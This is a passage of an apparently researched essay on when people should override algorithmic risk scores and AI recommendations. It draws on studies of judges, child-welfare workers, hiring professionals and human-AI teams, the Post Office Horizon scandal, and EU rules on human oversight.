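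Race may still explain this pattern. Judges could already see the risk levels before 2011, so the recommendations gave most of them little new information. Albright argues that the recommendations worked mainly by protecting judges from blame, because a judge who followed one could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. Kentucky's judges are elected, and those in racially mixed counties may have expected the recommendations to protect them less. If so, they were responding to prejudice they expected from voters, even though each judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

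Racially mixed counties in Kentucky tend to be urban, and city judges may have followed the recommendations less for reasons unrelated to race. The link between a judge's share of Black defendants and their response to the law is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether the county is rural. Differences in the judges' experience, in local crime and in whether they faced an opponent at the last election do not explain the pattern.

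It is less clear whether individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) is an earlier analysis of 383,080 decisions about male defendants. At low risk, differences between judges again explained most of the growth in the racial gap, but at moderate risk the gap remained even after the analysis allowed each judge's strictness to change from month to month. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. This is plausible, since "moderate" is vague enough for a judge to interpret it using a stereotype.

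The Kentucky evidence for prejudice in individual judges is only suggestive. The 2024 analysis, which combined low and moderate risk, found little racial difference within individual judges' decisions, and the abstract of a newer version, Albright (2025), doesn't mention race. The mid-Atlantic bail study gives stronger evidence, because the same judges became stricter after an unrelated violent arrest, almost entirely towards non-white defendants.

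### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia's courts use a risk score for a different decision, the sentence after a conviction. Since July 2002, people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud have received a score if they have no violent convictions and the sentencing guidelines call for jail or prison. The state originally set the cut-off so that the 25 percent with the lowest risk would get a recommendation for a lighter alternative, such as probation instead of jail. The judge sees the recommendation as a ticked box on the cover sheet of the case papers.

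Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that recommending a lighter alternative to jail or prison affected sentencing. Defendants who only just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who only just missed it. Even so, fewer than half of the defendants with the recommendation received the alternative.

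Judges departed from the scores most clearly for the young. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so the score gives it a lot of weight, and few defendants under 23 count as low risk. Introducing the score did make sentences harsher for them compared with those of older people, but by much less than it would have if judges had followed it strictly:

| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older ones | Actual | If judges had always followed the score |
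|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

Judges' discretion thus spared young defendants about three quarters of the extra harshness. Prosecutors probably share the responsibility, because most convictions come from guilty pleas and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence. This leniency isn't favouritism in the sense used here, since nothing suggests that judges had ties to these defendants.

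It was also probably a legitimate aim. Slobogin and Stevenson (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, explain that youth counts in two opposite ways at sentencing. A 19-year-old is more likely than a 40-year-old to offend again, which is a reason for a longer sentence, but is less to blame for the same act, which is a reason for a shorter one. The score includes only the first, so a judge who adds the second is not double counting or making a poor forecast. *Young and Dangerous*, a law review article on risk tools, argues that punishing young people more harshly than older ones for the same conduct contradicts centuries of legal doctrine.

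Stevenson and Doleac infer the judges' motive from the pattern of sentences and from legal tradition, so some of the leniency may have had other causes, such as sympathy for defendants who remind judges of their own children. The argument about blame applies to punishment, so leniency towards young defendants would be much harder to justify in bail decisions, which are meant to depend only on risk.

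The researchers found no robust evidence that introducing the score reduced reoffending, and they think one reason is that judges were unwilling to lock up the young people it rated as dangerous. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, they would have used jail and prison less overall but given young people longer sentences.

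Stevenson and Doleac also suspect that earlier studies overestimated judges' forecasting errors, because those studies counted deliberate leniency towards the young as bad prediction.

Across Virginia, the researchers found no evidence that the score widened the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase. The gap did grow in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges were more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score.

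Strict adherence might not have closed that gap. In simulations, it slightly widened racial differences, though this result depends on the method. Judges' leniency towards young defendants may have reduced those differences, since Black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger than white ones, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note. A court that stopped this leniency could therefore treat Black defendants more harshly, even if it also stopped some prejudice.

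### Recruiters and bankers with a fair or a biased AI

European law relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination by AI systems. This works only if people reject biased advice and accept fair advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether they do in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

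The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and played a game in which they received a loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, based on gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. They earned more if the applicant they chose solved more sums or repaid more.

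The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. The first 460 decided without AI help. Another 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI model, which used all six facts and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The remaining 474 saw grades from a "fair" model, which did not use gender or nationality. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

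The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical, as they were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. They did not follow either model very closely. Even when the two applicants' overall grades were two steps apart, they chose the one with the better grade only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

Still, the advice changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without a model favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, which was biased, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians, even though the model had only a weak influence on each choice. The paper shows the size of these shifts only in charts, but the reversal for gender is clear.

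The professionals had also stated their preferences before they began. About 60 percent preferred German applicants, and people in each country tended to prefer their own nationality, which is favouritism based on a group tie. Those who stated a stronger preference acted on it more, and this effect was equally large whether they had the fair model, the generic model or no model. The fair model therefore did not restrain people's preferences. It also did not help them discriminate more precisely, as some researchers had feared it would.

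Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic model more often when it agreed with their preferences. This can happen even if nobody uses the advice selectively. Suppose the model raises everyone's chance of choosing the man in a pair by 5 percentage points. Someone who would have chosen him 60 percent of the time now chooses him 65 percent of the time, and someone who would have chosen him 40 percent of the time now chooses him 45 percent. The first person seems to trust the model much more, although it influenced both equally.

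The experiment is direct evidence that group preferences persist when people receive fair advice, and its random assignment makes it stronger evidence on this point than court records. But the stakes were only a few euros, the applicants were strangers described in a table, and nobody had to justify a choice to a manager. Having to do so in a real firm could increase or reduce the influence of these preferences. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so an employer's preferences may matter as much as the decision-maker's own.

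### Raising and lowering the same score

An earlier experiment measured how far people move a risk score for defendants of different races. In March 2019, Green and Chen asked 1,156 people in the United States to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial (*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*). The participants were ordinary people working online, not judges. Each read 40 short profiles, which included the defendant's race, and gave a risk between 0 and 100 percent in steps of ten. Most also saw a risk score that did not use race.

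Participants on average rated Black defendants as riskier than the score indicated and white defendants as less risky, no matter how the researchers presented the score. When participants simply saw the number, the average difference was 2.3 points. This is small for one defendant, but if a court used a fixed cut-off, it would move some defendants across it.

The score also influenced predictions unequally. Green and Chen measured its influence as:

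influence = (*p* − *b*) ÷ (*r* − *b*)

The score's influence measures how far a person who saw it shifted towards it from the average prediction of people who did not see it. An influence of 0 means the person ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it completely. When the score was higher than the average unaided prediction, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. For example, if people would have predicted a 30 percent risk without the score and the score was 50 percent, they would raise their prediction to 40 percent for a Black defendant and about 32 percent for a white defendant.

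The racial difference in how far participants moved from the score depended on how they used it. The difference was smallest, at 0.6 points, when participants had to make their own prediction before seeing the score and then revise it. It was largest, at 4.1 points, when they learned after each prediction what the defendant had done. One possible reason is that each outcome was a yes or no. After seeing the first one, many participants began to predict risks close to 0 or 100 percent, which made them less accurate and left more room for bias.

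Some of the shift by race could have improved the predictions if the score understated the real difference between the groups. Of the 300 defendants in the sample, 40 percent of the Black defendants and 21 percent of the white defendants had in fact missed court or been arrested. Participants who saw the score predicted less well than the score alone, so their changes did harm on average, but that doesn't show how much of the harm came from the shift by race. The experiment is good evidence that people can apply the same score unequally without intending to, since only 4.4 percent of participants said they had considered race. It is weaker evidence about how much this happens in court, partly because judges have more training and more to lose.

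### When a tie brings knowledge

An official with a tie to someone may also know more about them. *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes* (Fisman, Paravisini and Vig, 2017) studied a bank in India that regularly moved its loan officers between branches. A borrower's officer might change from someone of the same religion or caste to someone from another group, for reasons unrelated to the borrower's finances.

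Borrowers received more credit and had to provide less collateral when the loan officer belonged to their own group. They also repaid better, and continued to do so after the officer had left. Favouritism could explain the easier terms, but it should lead to more defaults, because the officer would be lending to people who didn't deserve it. Loan sizes also varied more within the officer's own group, which suggests that officers could tell reliable borrowers from unreliable ones. The evidence is indirect, because the study examined lending in general and not overrides.

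Knowledge of this kind can still produce unequal results. Suppose a loan officer overrides a credit score only when certain that it is too low. The officer knows enough to do this for 20 percent of rejected applicants from the officer's own community and 5 percent of those from elsewhere. Every override is sound and nobody receives a favour, but rejected applicants from the officer's community are four times as likely to benefit. Equally reliable applicants from elsewhere lose out because nobody at the bank knows them.

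Outcomes can help show whether an override reflects knowledge or favour. For example, a probation officer might move 100 people from their own neighbourhood to a lower risk level, when 20 percent of people with the same scores are normally arrested. If police arrest only eight of the 100, the officer probably knew something useful. If they arrest 20, the officer's connection to the neighbourhood added nothing to the score, and if they arrest 30, the officer chose people who were riskier than their scores suggested. By this test, the federal probation officers who moved 175 people down to low risk seem to have known something useful, although the study did not record whether the officers had ties to any of those people.

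Good average results can include a few favours. If an officer makes 95 well-informed changes and five to help friends, the overall results will still look good. To detect those five, a researcher would need to know who the friends are.

The override studies from Kentucky, Virginia and the federal probation service compare people by characteristics such as race, age and sex, not by whether the official went to school with them, is related to them or supports the same party. Officials who do someone a favour also have good reason to record a different explanation. The lack of direct evidence in these studies therefore doesn't show that overrides for friends, relatives and political allies are rare.

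A better study would link override records to records of possible ties, such as shared employers, schools, addresses or political donations. It would work best where cases are assigned to officials at random. Researchers could then compare how often officials lower the result for people they have ties to with how often other officials lower it for similar people. If the officials with ties did so more often and those cases turned out worse, favouritism would be the likely explanation.

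### Workers who narrowed a racial gap

Overrides can also make results more equal. At the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, workers see a risk score for each call but decide for themselves whether the county should investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of these decisions. If the algorithm had decided alone, the share of Black children whose cases led to an investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children, but with the workers' decisions the difference was 9 points.

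In interviews, workers described looking at the family's whole situation and making allowances for what the algorithm could not take into account. In Kentucky, by contrast, discretion widened the gap that the scores alone would have produced. The effect of human judgement on inequality therefore depends on the people, the tool and what each takes into account.

A narrower gap does not prove that the decisions were better. Suppose an algorithm would investigate 70 percent of cases in one group and 50 percent in another. If workers ignored it in half of all cases and tossed a coin instead, they would investigate 60 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second, halving the gap without knowing anything about the children. The interviews suggest that the hotline's workers were far more thoughtful than that, but only evidence about what later happened to the children can show whether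 the workers chose the right cases.

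## When is overriding the right thing to do?

Overriding an automated decision is right when someone has good reason to think that it is wrong for the case in front of them, or that it addresses a different question from the one they have to decide. The best argument for allowing overrides is that an error in how a program reads a database affects every similar case until someone notices and has the authority to act, whereas an official who misreads a file gets only one case wrong.

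Most of the evidence against overrides comes from systems that were working as intended, such as the federal probation service's risk score. That evidence is a poor guide to what people should do when a system breaks down or is given a case it can't handle.

### Four good reasons to override

Sometimes the person knows a decisive fact that the system does not take into account, as in a broken-leg case. Suppose a caller tells a child-welfare hotline that a man who once seriously injured a child moved in with a family last night. The family's records don't mention him, so the risk score is low, but the worker should send an investigator.

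An input can also be wrong. A bail judge may notice that a defendant's report includes a conviction belonging to another man with the same name. The ideal remedy is to correct the entry and recalculate the score, because the rest of the report is still useful. If there is no time to do that, the judge can override the score instead.

A case may be unlike those used to validate the system. Suppose a model predicts harm to children partly from a family's earlier contacts with local services. A family that arrived from abroad last month has no such contacts and gets a low score, but the model learned to link "no contacts" with low risk from families who had lived in the area for years. The worker has reason to give the score less weight, but still needs other evidence to judge whether the true risk is higher or lower.

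The remaining reason to override is that the system leaves out a legitimate aim. A child-protection score may rank children by risk, while an agency with few investigators wants to know where a visit would do the most good. Suppose one child has a 40 percent risk of harm, which a visit would reduce only to 38 percent because a social worker already sees the family every week. Another child has a 20 percent risk, which a visit would cut to 10 percent. The score ranks the first child higher, but a visit to the second would prevent five times as much harm.

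All four reasons are specific enough for a colleague to check. A vague sense that a score is too low doesn't justify an override, and neither does a fact the score already counts, such as the substance abuse that probation officers often cited.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The hotline in Allegheny County offered a rare chance to see whether people notice when a system's inputs are wrong. The county's tool, introduced in August 2016, estimates the risk that each child will be placed outside the home and the risk that someone will call about the child again. It turns both into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the highest score of any child on the call. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, a flag appears, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

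The faulty database queries described earlier made some of these scores wrong. For each call, De-Arteaga and colleagues had both the score the worker saw and the score that should have appeared, so they could test whether workers simply followed the displayed score. If they did, they would investigate the same share of calls with a given displayed score, whether or not that score was correct.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of the calls whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the rest. Calls that should have carried the flag led to an investigation about equally often whatever score appeared, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

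These extra investigations generally seem to have been worthwhile. After investigators visited families in the 11 to 15 band, the county provided services in more than half of the cases whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all flagged calls and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. They were right to investigate mistaken flags less often, but a 2022 reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues found only 41 such calls, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The reanalysis also found hints of automation bias. Workers seemed to investigate wrongly flagged calls more often than similar calls without a flag, and those investigations less often led to services or a reopened case.

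Unlike the tool, the workers heard what the caller said and could look up the family's history in the county's data system, where the records were correct even when the tool had counted them as zero. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score. It is unclear whether staff who had always worked with the tool would have done as well.

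The tool displayed a number without the facts it was based on. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that showing those facts might have helped workers spot the fault, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

The main weakness of this natural test is that the fault was not random. The 2022 reanalysis compared calls that should have had the same score. Those whose displayed score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated and, once investigated, about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. They were evidently riskier than even the correct score implied. Workers may therefore have been responding to an alarming call or a worrying file, without realising the score was wrong. The children benefited either way, but the study provides stronger evidence that people use other information than that they can detect a faulty system.

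### A trial that left workers free to disagree

The best evidence that people can use a sound score without simply following it comes from a randomised trial in another US county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children whom callers had reported to child protection. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the agency was to remove the child from home within two years. The teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available, and were free to ignore it.

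Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the group without. The teams investigated about 30 percent of families whether or not they had the score, and surprisingly, having it didn't lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Investigators, who didn't normally learn the score, found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6 percent in the group without.

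The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When teams had the score, they wrote more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The score summarised the family's history, which probably left them more time to think about the new allegation. Almost all the benefits came in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Teams may also have considered where a visit would help most, as in the example of the two children above.

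Some children had the highest possible score, 20, but the team decided not to investigate. When teams could not see the score, these children later suffered much more harm than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations on an index of hospital visits, compared with only 0.1 when teams could see it. Teams that saw the score and overrode it were therefore usually right, although the difference between the two groups falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07).

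The trial had no group of families whose cases were decided by the algorithm alone, because the law didn't allow it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the highest-scoring 30 percent. They favoured the algorithm by assuming that children whom only the workers would have investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. Under realistic assumptions about how much a visit helps, teams with the score still did slightly better than the estimate for the algorithm alone, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that the score helped workers who were free to disagree with it, but weaker evidence that they improved on the score.

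The tool's designers had deliberately limited it to past records. Workers knew it did not account for the new allegation, so they knew what they had to add.

### What college advisers learn from students

Advisers at Georgia State University also had information that no database contained. They worked in a programme that used a system to flag students at risk of doing badly. A trial randomly assigned 1,037 new students to the programme or to ordinary advice. After four years, students in the programme had an average grade 0.16 points higher, and after six years their graduation rate was 7 percent higher. But the programme also gave each adviser far fewer students, and none of the ten other institutions in the trial had significant gains. It is therefore unclear how much the advisers' own judgement contributed.

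In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) paired students who had nearly identical records when they enrolled. They randomly swapped the actions that advisers had taken for the two students in a pair, such as correcting a timetable, and checked whether this weakened the link between the actions and the students' later results. If it did, the advisers' actions were related to the results in a way that the records couldn't explain. Five of the 20 kinds of action passed this test, and these five made up about two thirds of the advisers' actions.

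Passing the test is necessary for expert judgement but doesn't prove it. Three of the five kinds of action predicted worse results, either because advisers took them when students were in trouble or because they did harm. A student who asks for help with next term's timetable probably already plans to come back, so timetable advice would predict staying at college even if it were useless. The pairing also used only facts from enrolment, so an adviser who merely reacted to last term's grades could pass, although an algorithm could use those grades too.

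Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They prove that data of this kind cannot establish expertise without further assumptions, and they call their evidence "suggestive (though not confirmatory)". They also had no access to the system's risk scores and couldn't see when an adviser disagreed with one, so the study is indirect evidence about overrides.

The advisers' notes give better evidence of what people can learn in conversation. One adviser chose classes in nearby buildings for a student whose health made walking difficult. Another discovered that a student was at college mainly because of pressure from their father, and looked for courses that might inspire the student. But by far the most common reason for asking a student to come in was that the student had missed an appointment or never made one, which a system could easily record.

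### When an institution won't question its computer

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows the harm of treating bad automated evidence as beyond question. Horizon, the software that kept the accounts of local branches, often showed shortfalls, and the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 of them between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Many went to prison, and thousands of subpostmasters lost their livelihoods after repaying losses that existed only in Horizon's records, as Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports.

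The clearest failure was in validation. A shortfall on Horizon was good evidence of missing money only if the software rarely produced one by mistake. In 2019 subpostmasters proved in the High Court that Horizon had caused their unexplained losses. The public inquiry later heard that the Post Office had known about bugs when it introduced the system, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer*. The evidence that reached the courts was not properly governed either. The same article reports that the Post Office prompted prosecution witnesses to change their statements and that lawyers hid evidence that would have weakened their cases.

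As with the sepsis alerts described earlier, when the real problem is rare, most reported cases can be false even if the error rate is low. If theft caused a shortfall at 20 of 10,000 branches in a year, and software faults created a false one at 1 percent of the honest branches, five out of six shortfalls would be false.

An innocent subpostmaster had the most important private information, that they had not taken the money, but could not set the figure aside. The inquiry concluded in its first volume that the Post Office's leaders should have known about Horizon's faults, yet they "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*). The Post Office (2025) has since admitted that it did not listen to postmasters. The inquiry has taken longer to decide who was at fault, and in July 2026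 its chair wrote that he was still some months from finishing the other five volumes (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

Subpostmasters needed someone with no stake in the result who could examine Horizon's faults and stop a case. Letting subpostmasters overrule the software themselves would not have been enough, because a subpostmaster who had stolen money would also have blamed the computer.

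Horizon was an accounting system, and managers, prosecutors and courts could all have refused to rely on its figures. The case is therefore an example of automation bias and deliberate concealment more than of a formal ban on overrides. But a ban would have the same effect whenever a system is wrong, because it would stop even people who knew about the fault from acting on it.

### Do people still add accuracy to stronger systems?

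In most experiments, a person working with an AI system does better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever had done better alone. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are mostly about people accepting or overriding AI.

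The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, people and AI together beat either one alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
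|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

A short calculation shows why both things matter. Let *a* be the share of cases that the system gets right, *h* the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its correct results that the person spoils. Then:

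change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *h* − *a* × *s*

Suppose a person corrects half of a system's mistakes and spoils one in ten of its correct results. The value of that person's overrides depends on the system:

| System's accuracy | Mistakes corrected per 100 cases | Correct results spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 | 7 | 78% |
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 86% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 9.9 | 89.6% |

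The person's judgement is equally good in every row, but it helps the weakest system and harms the other two. To improve on a system that is right 90 percent of the time, people must be more than nine times as likely to override a mistake as a correct result. At 99 percent, they must be more than 99 times as likely. In the bird task, participants evidently chose well when to override, because they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes the AI made in every 100 pictures. In the hotel review task, they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

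More capable AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 figure, so it doesn't prove that the shortfall has grown. The agents may also have misread some papers, as the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

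In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much people could add to an AI's accuracy. They gave questions on science, facts, long texts and deception to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The AI was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time. A rule that chose between the two answers according to how confident each side was reached 69.3 percent, only 0.4 points higher than the AI alone.

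People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe could have reached about 78 percent accuracy. The rule missed nearly all of this gain because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In another test, people saw the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's 37.7 percent, but mostly because they accepted its correct suggestions. They got only slightly better at catching its mistakes, and that improvement could be due to chance.

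The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have corrected more mistakes. But stronger models than GPT-5-mini probably leave fewer mistakes to correct.

People in these tests were mostly given the same question as the AI, so they could contribute skill but little private information. A better model makes human skill less valuable, but it still lacks any information that nobody has entered, such as the fact that a man moved in last night. This may be why the child-protection workers could add something to a good score while the people in Xu and colleagues' study added so little. Overrides will therefore become harder to justify if systems gain access to more of what people know.

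Some people are also better than others at choosing which decisions to override, even within one job. About 10 percent of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm, which did better than nearly all the other judges. Confidence is a poor way to identify people who override well, because those who often override wrongly may feel just as sure.

A system can make the choice easier by giving advice only where people need it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this in an online experiment where each participant made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. The most successful algorithm aimed its recommendations at applicants people tend to be unsure about. Participants who received this advice chose better than those without advice, and better than the best algorithm did alone. To build such a system, an employer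 would need to know which applicants its managers misjudge without help and which turn out to be good workers.

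## Which rules keep good overrides and stop bad ones?

Institutions control overrides in many ways, but researchers have tested hardly any of them. Written reasons and a supervisor's approval are the most familiar controls. US federal probation had both, but its discretionary overrides still made predictions less accurate. European law mainly protects the power to override and does little to prevent its misuse.

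### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in education, asylum and criminal justice. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation, but the article sets no test for when they should.

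These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but an amending law postponed them. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that this law took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

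Article 14 also requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the act names, so algorithm aversion isn't mentioned. They warn that a supplier could try to comply by designing a system that encourages people to correct it too often. The extra mistakes would then harm the organisation using the system and the people it assesses. They suggest lawmakers may have accepted this to keep decisions in human hands.

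The duty would also be hard to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves that a reviewer was biased, and the organisation that uses the system controls many of the causes of bias, such as workload. A separate article requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't mention automation bias.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts significant decisions that a computer makes with no human involvement. It allows them only when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Guidelines from the research project PANELFIT say the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the result, and should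 assess all the relevant data, including anything new from the person affected. The guidelines also expect the reviewer to correct biases the machine creates, but Article 22 has no matching safeguard against the reviewer's own biases.

EU governments agreed their position on a reform of the GDPR on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). The digital rights group EDRi believes the original proposal would have weakened Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* notes that an early draft of the governments' compromise dropped that part.

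### Mistaken assumptions about reviewers

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes the reviewer's weaknesses more seriously. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists assumptions that make human oversight look safer than it is, including the assumption that reviewers are free to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were officially allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above.

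Another assumption is that reviewers have "fitting intentions", meaning they are trying to reduce the risks to everyone affected. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many didn't check them properly, partly because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

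A 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues gives four conditions for effective oversight. One is fitting intentions, which the EDPS borrows. Another is self-control, which a tired or drunk reviewer lacks, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). These two conditions cover most of the distorting influences in the earlier sections, and neither appears in Article 14.

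Some remedies for automation bias could make bad overrides more common. The EDPS recommends showing trainees examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias. But people who have seen an algorithm fail tend to avoid it even when it performs better than they do. Training should therefore also include cases where a confident person wrongly overruled the system.

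### Written reasons and a supervisor's approval

Requiring a written reason is meant to stop overrides based on a mood, a habit or a vague impression. An officer who has to name a fact that supports the override may realise that there isn't one. If the officer does name one, a colleague can check it later.

The evidence that requiring a justification and a supervisor's approval prevents bad overrides is poor. Federal probation officers had to justify each discretionary override in full and get a supervisor's approval, yet over half of their reasons concerned factors that the risk score already measured, so those factors were counted twice. The same rule applied to all the officers, so the results can't show whether overrides would have been worse without it. It might be better to require officers to name a fact the score leaves out and say where someone else can check it, but no study covered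 here has tested this.

Institutions usually demand reasons only for overrides, so accepting a result takes less work than rejecting it, even when the result is wrong. Suppose an officer doubts the system in 40 cases and is right about 24 of them. If she doesn't have to give reasons, she overrides all 40, correcting 24 errors and creating 16. If she must fill in a form for each override, she overrides only 20. The form helps if she drops her weakest doubts, since she might then correct 18 errors and create only 2. But if she drops whichever cases come up on busy afternoons, she will correct about 12 errors and create 8. To avoid paperwork, she will also have accepted about 12 wrong results that she doubted.

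The form also makes overriding personally risky for officers. They can blame the system for a wrong result they accept, but a wrong override leaves a signed document explaining their mistake.

An institution can reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of accepted cases, or by asking people to record their own judgement before they see the system's result. The EDPS suggests the second option for work that isn't urgent. In Green and Chen's online experiment, the racial difference in how far people moved from the score was smallest when they made their own prediction first. However, people may become attached to their first answer.

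Requiring a supervisor's approval can stop an override that comes from one officer's bad mood or personal friendship, but it does little about a pressure they both feel, such as fear of blame for a later crime. Supervisors can also block good overrides, as the Polish managers did.

### Recusal and pay rules

Recusal means that an official with a personal or financial interest in a case hands it to someone else. Evidence from lending shows that pay affects decisions, so people whose pay doesn't depend on the result would probably make fewer bad overrides. The rule must also cover whoever enters the data, because the European bank's loan officers got around a complete ban on overrides by changing the inputs.

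Rules about individual pay don't remove pressure on the whole organisation, such as a rating agency's need to keep its clients.

None of the studies in the earlier sections tested recusal for overrides. Recusal depends on officials admitting their ties, and those who intend to do a favour have the most reason to hide them. Rotating staff regularly doesn't depend on their honesty. The EDPS describes a proposal by Laux to rotate people in oversight roles or limit their terms.

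Both measures can lose useful knowledge, such as what the Indian bank's loan officers seem to have known about borrowers from their own group. An institution could keep some of this knowledge by letting the official with the connection give evidence while a colleague decides.

### A second reviewer

The EDPS describes two ways for a second person to check a decision. The reviewer can see the first person's decision and confirm or challenge it, as most supervisors do, or judge the case without knowing that decision. The second method protects better against one person's mood, interest or friendship, because the first opinion can't influence the reviewer.

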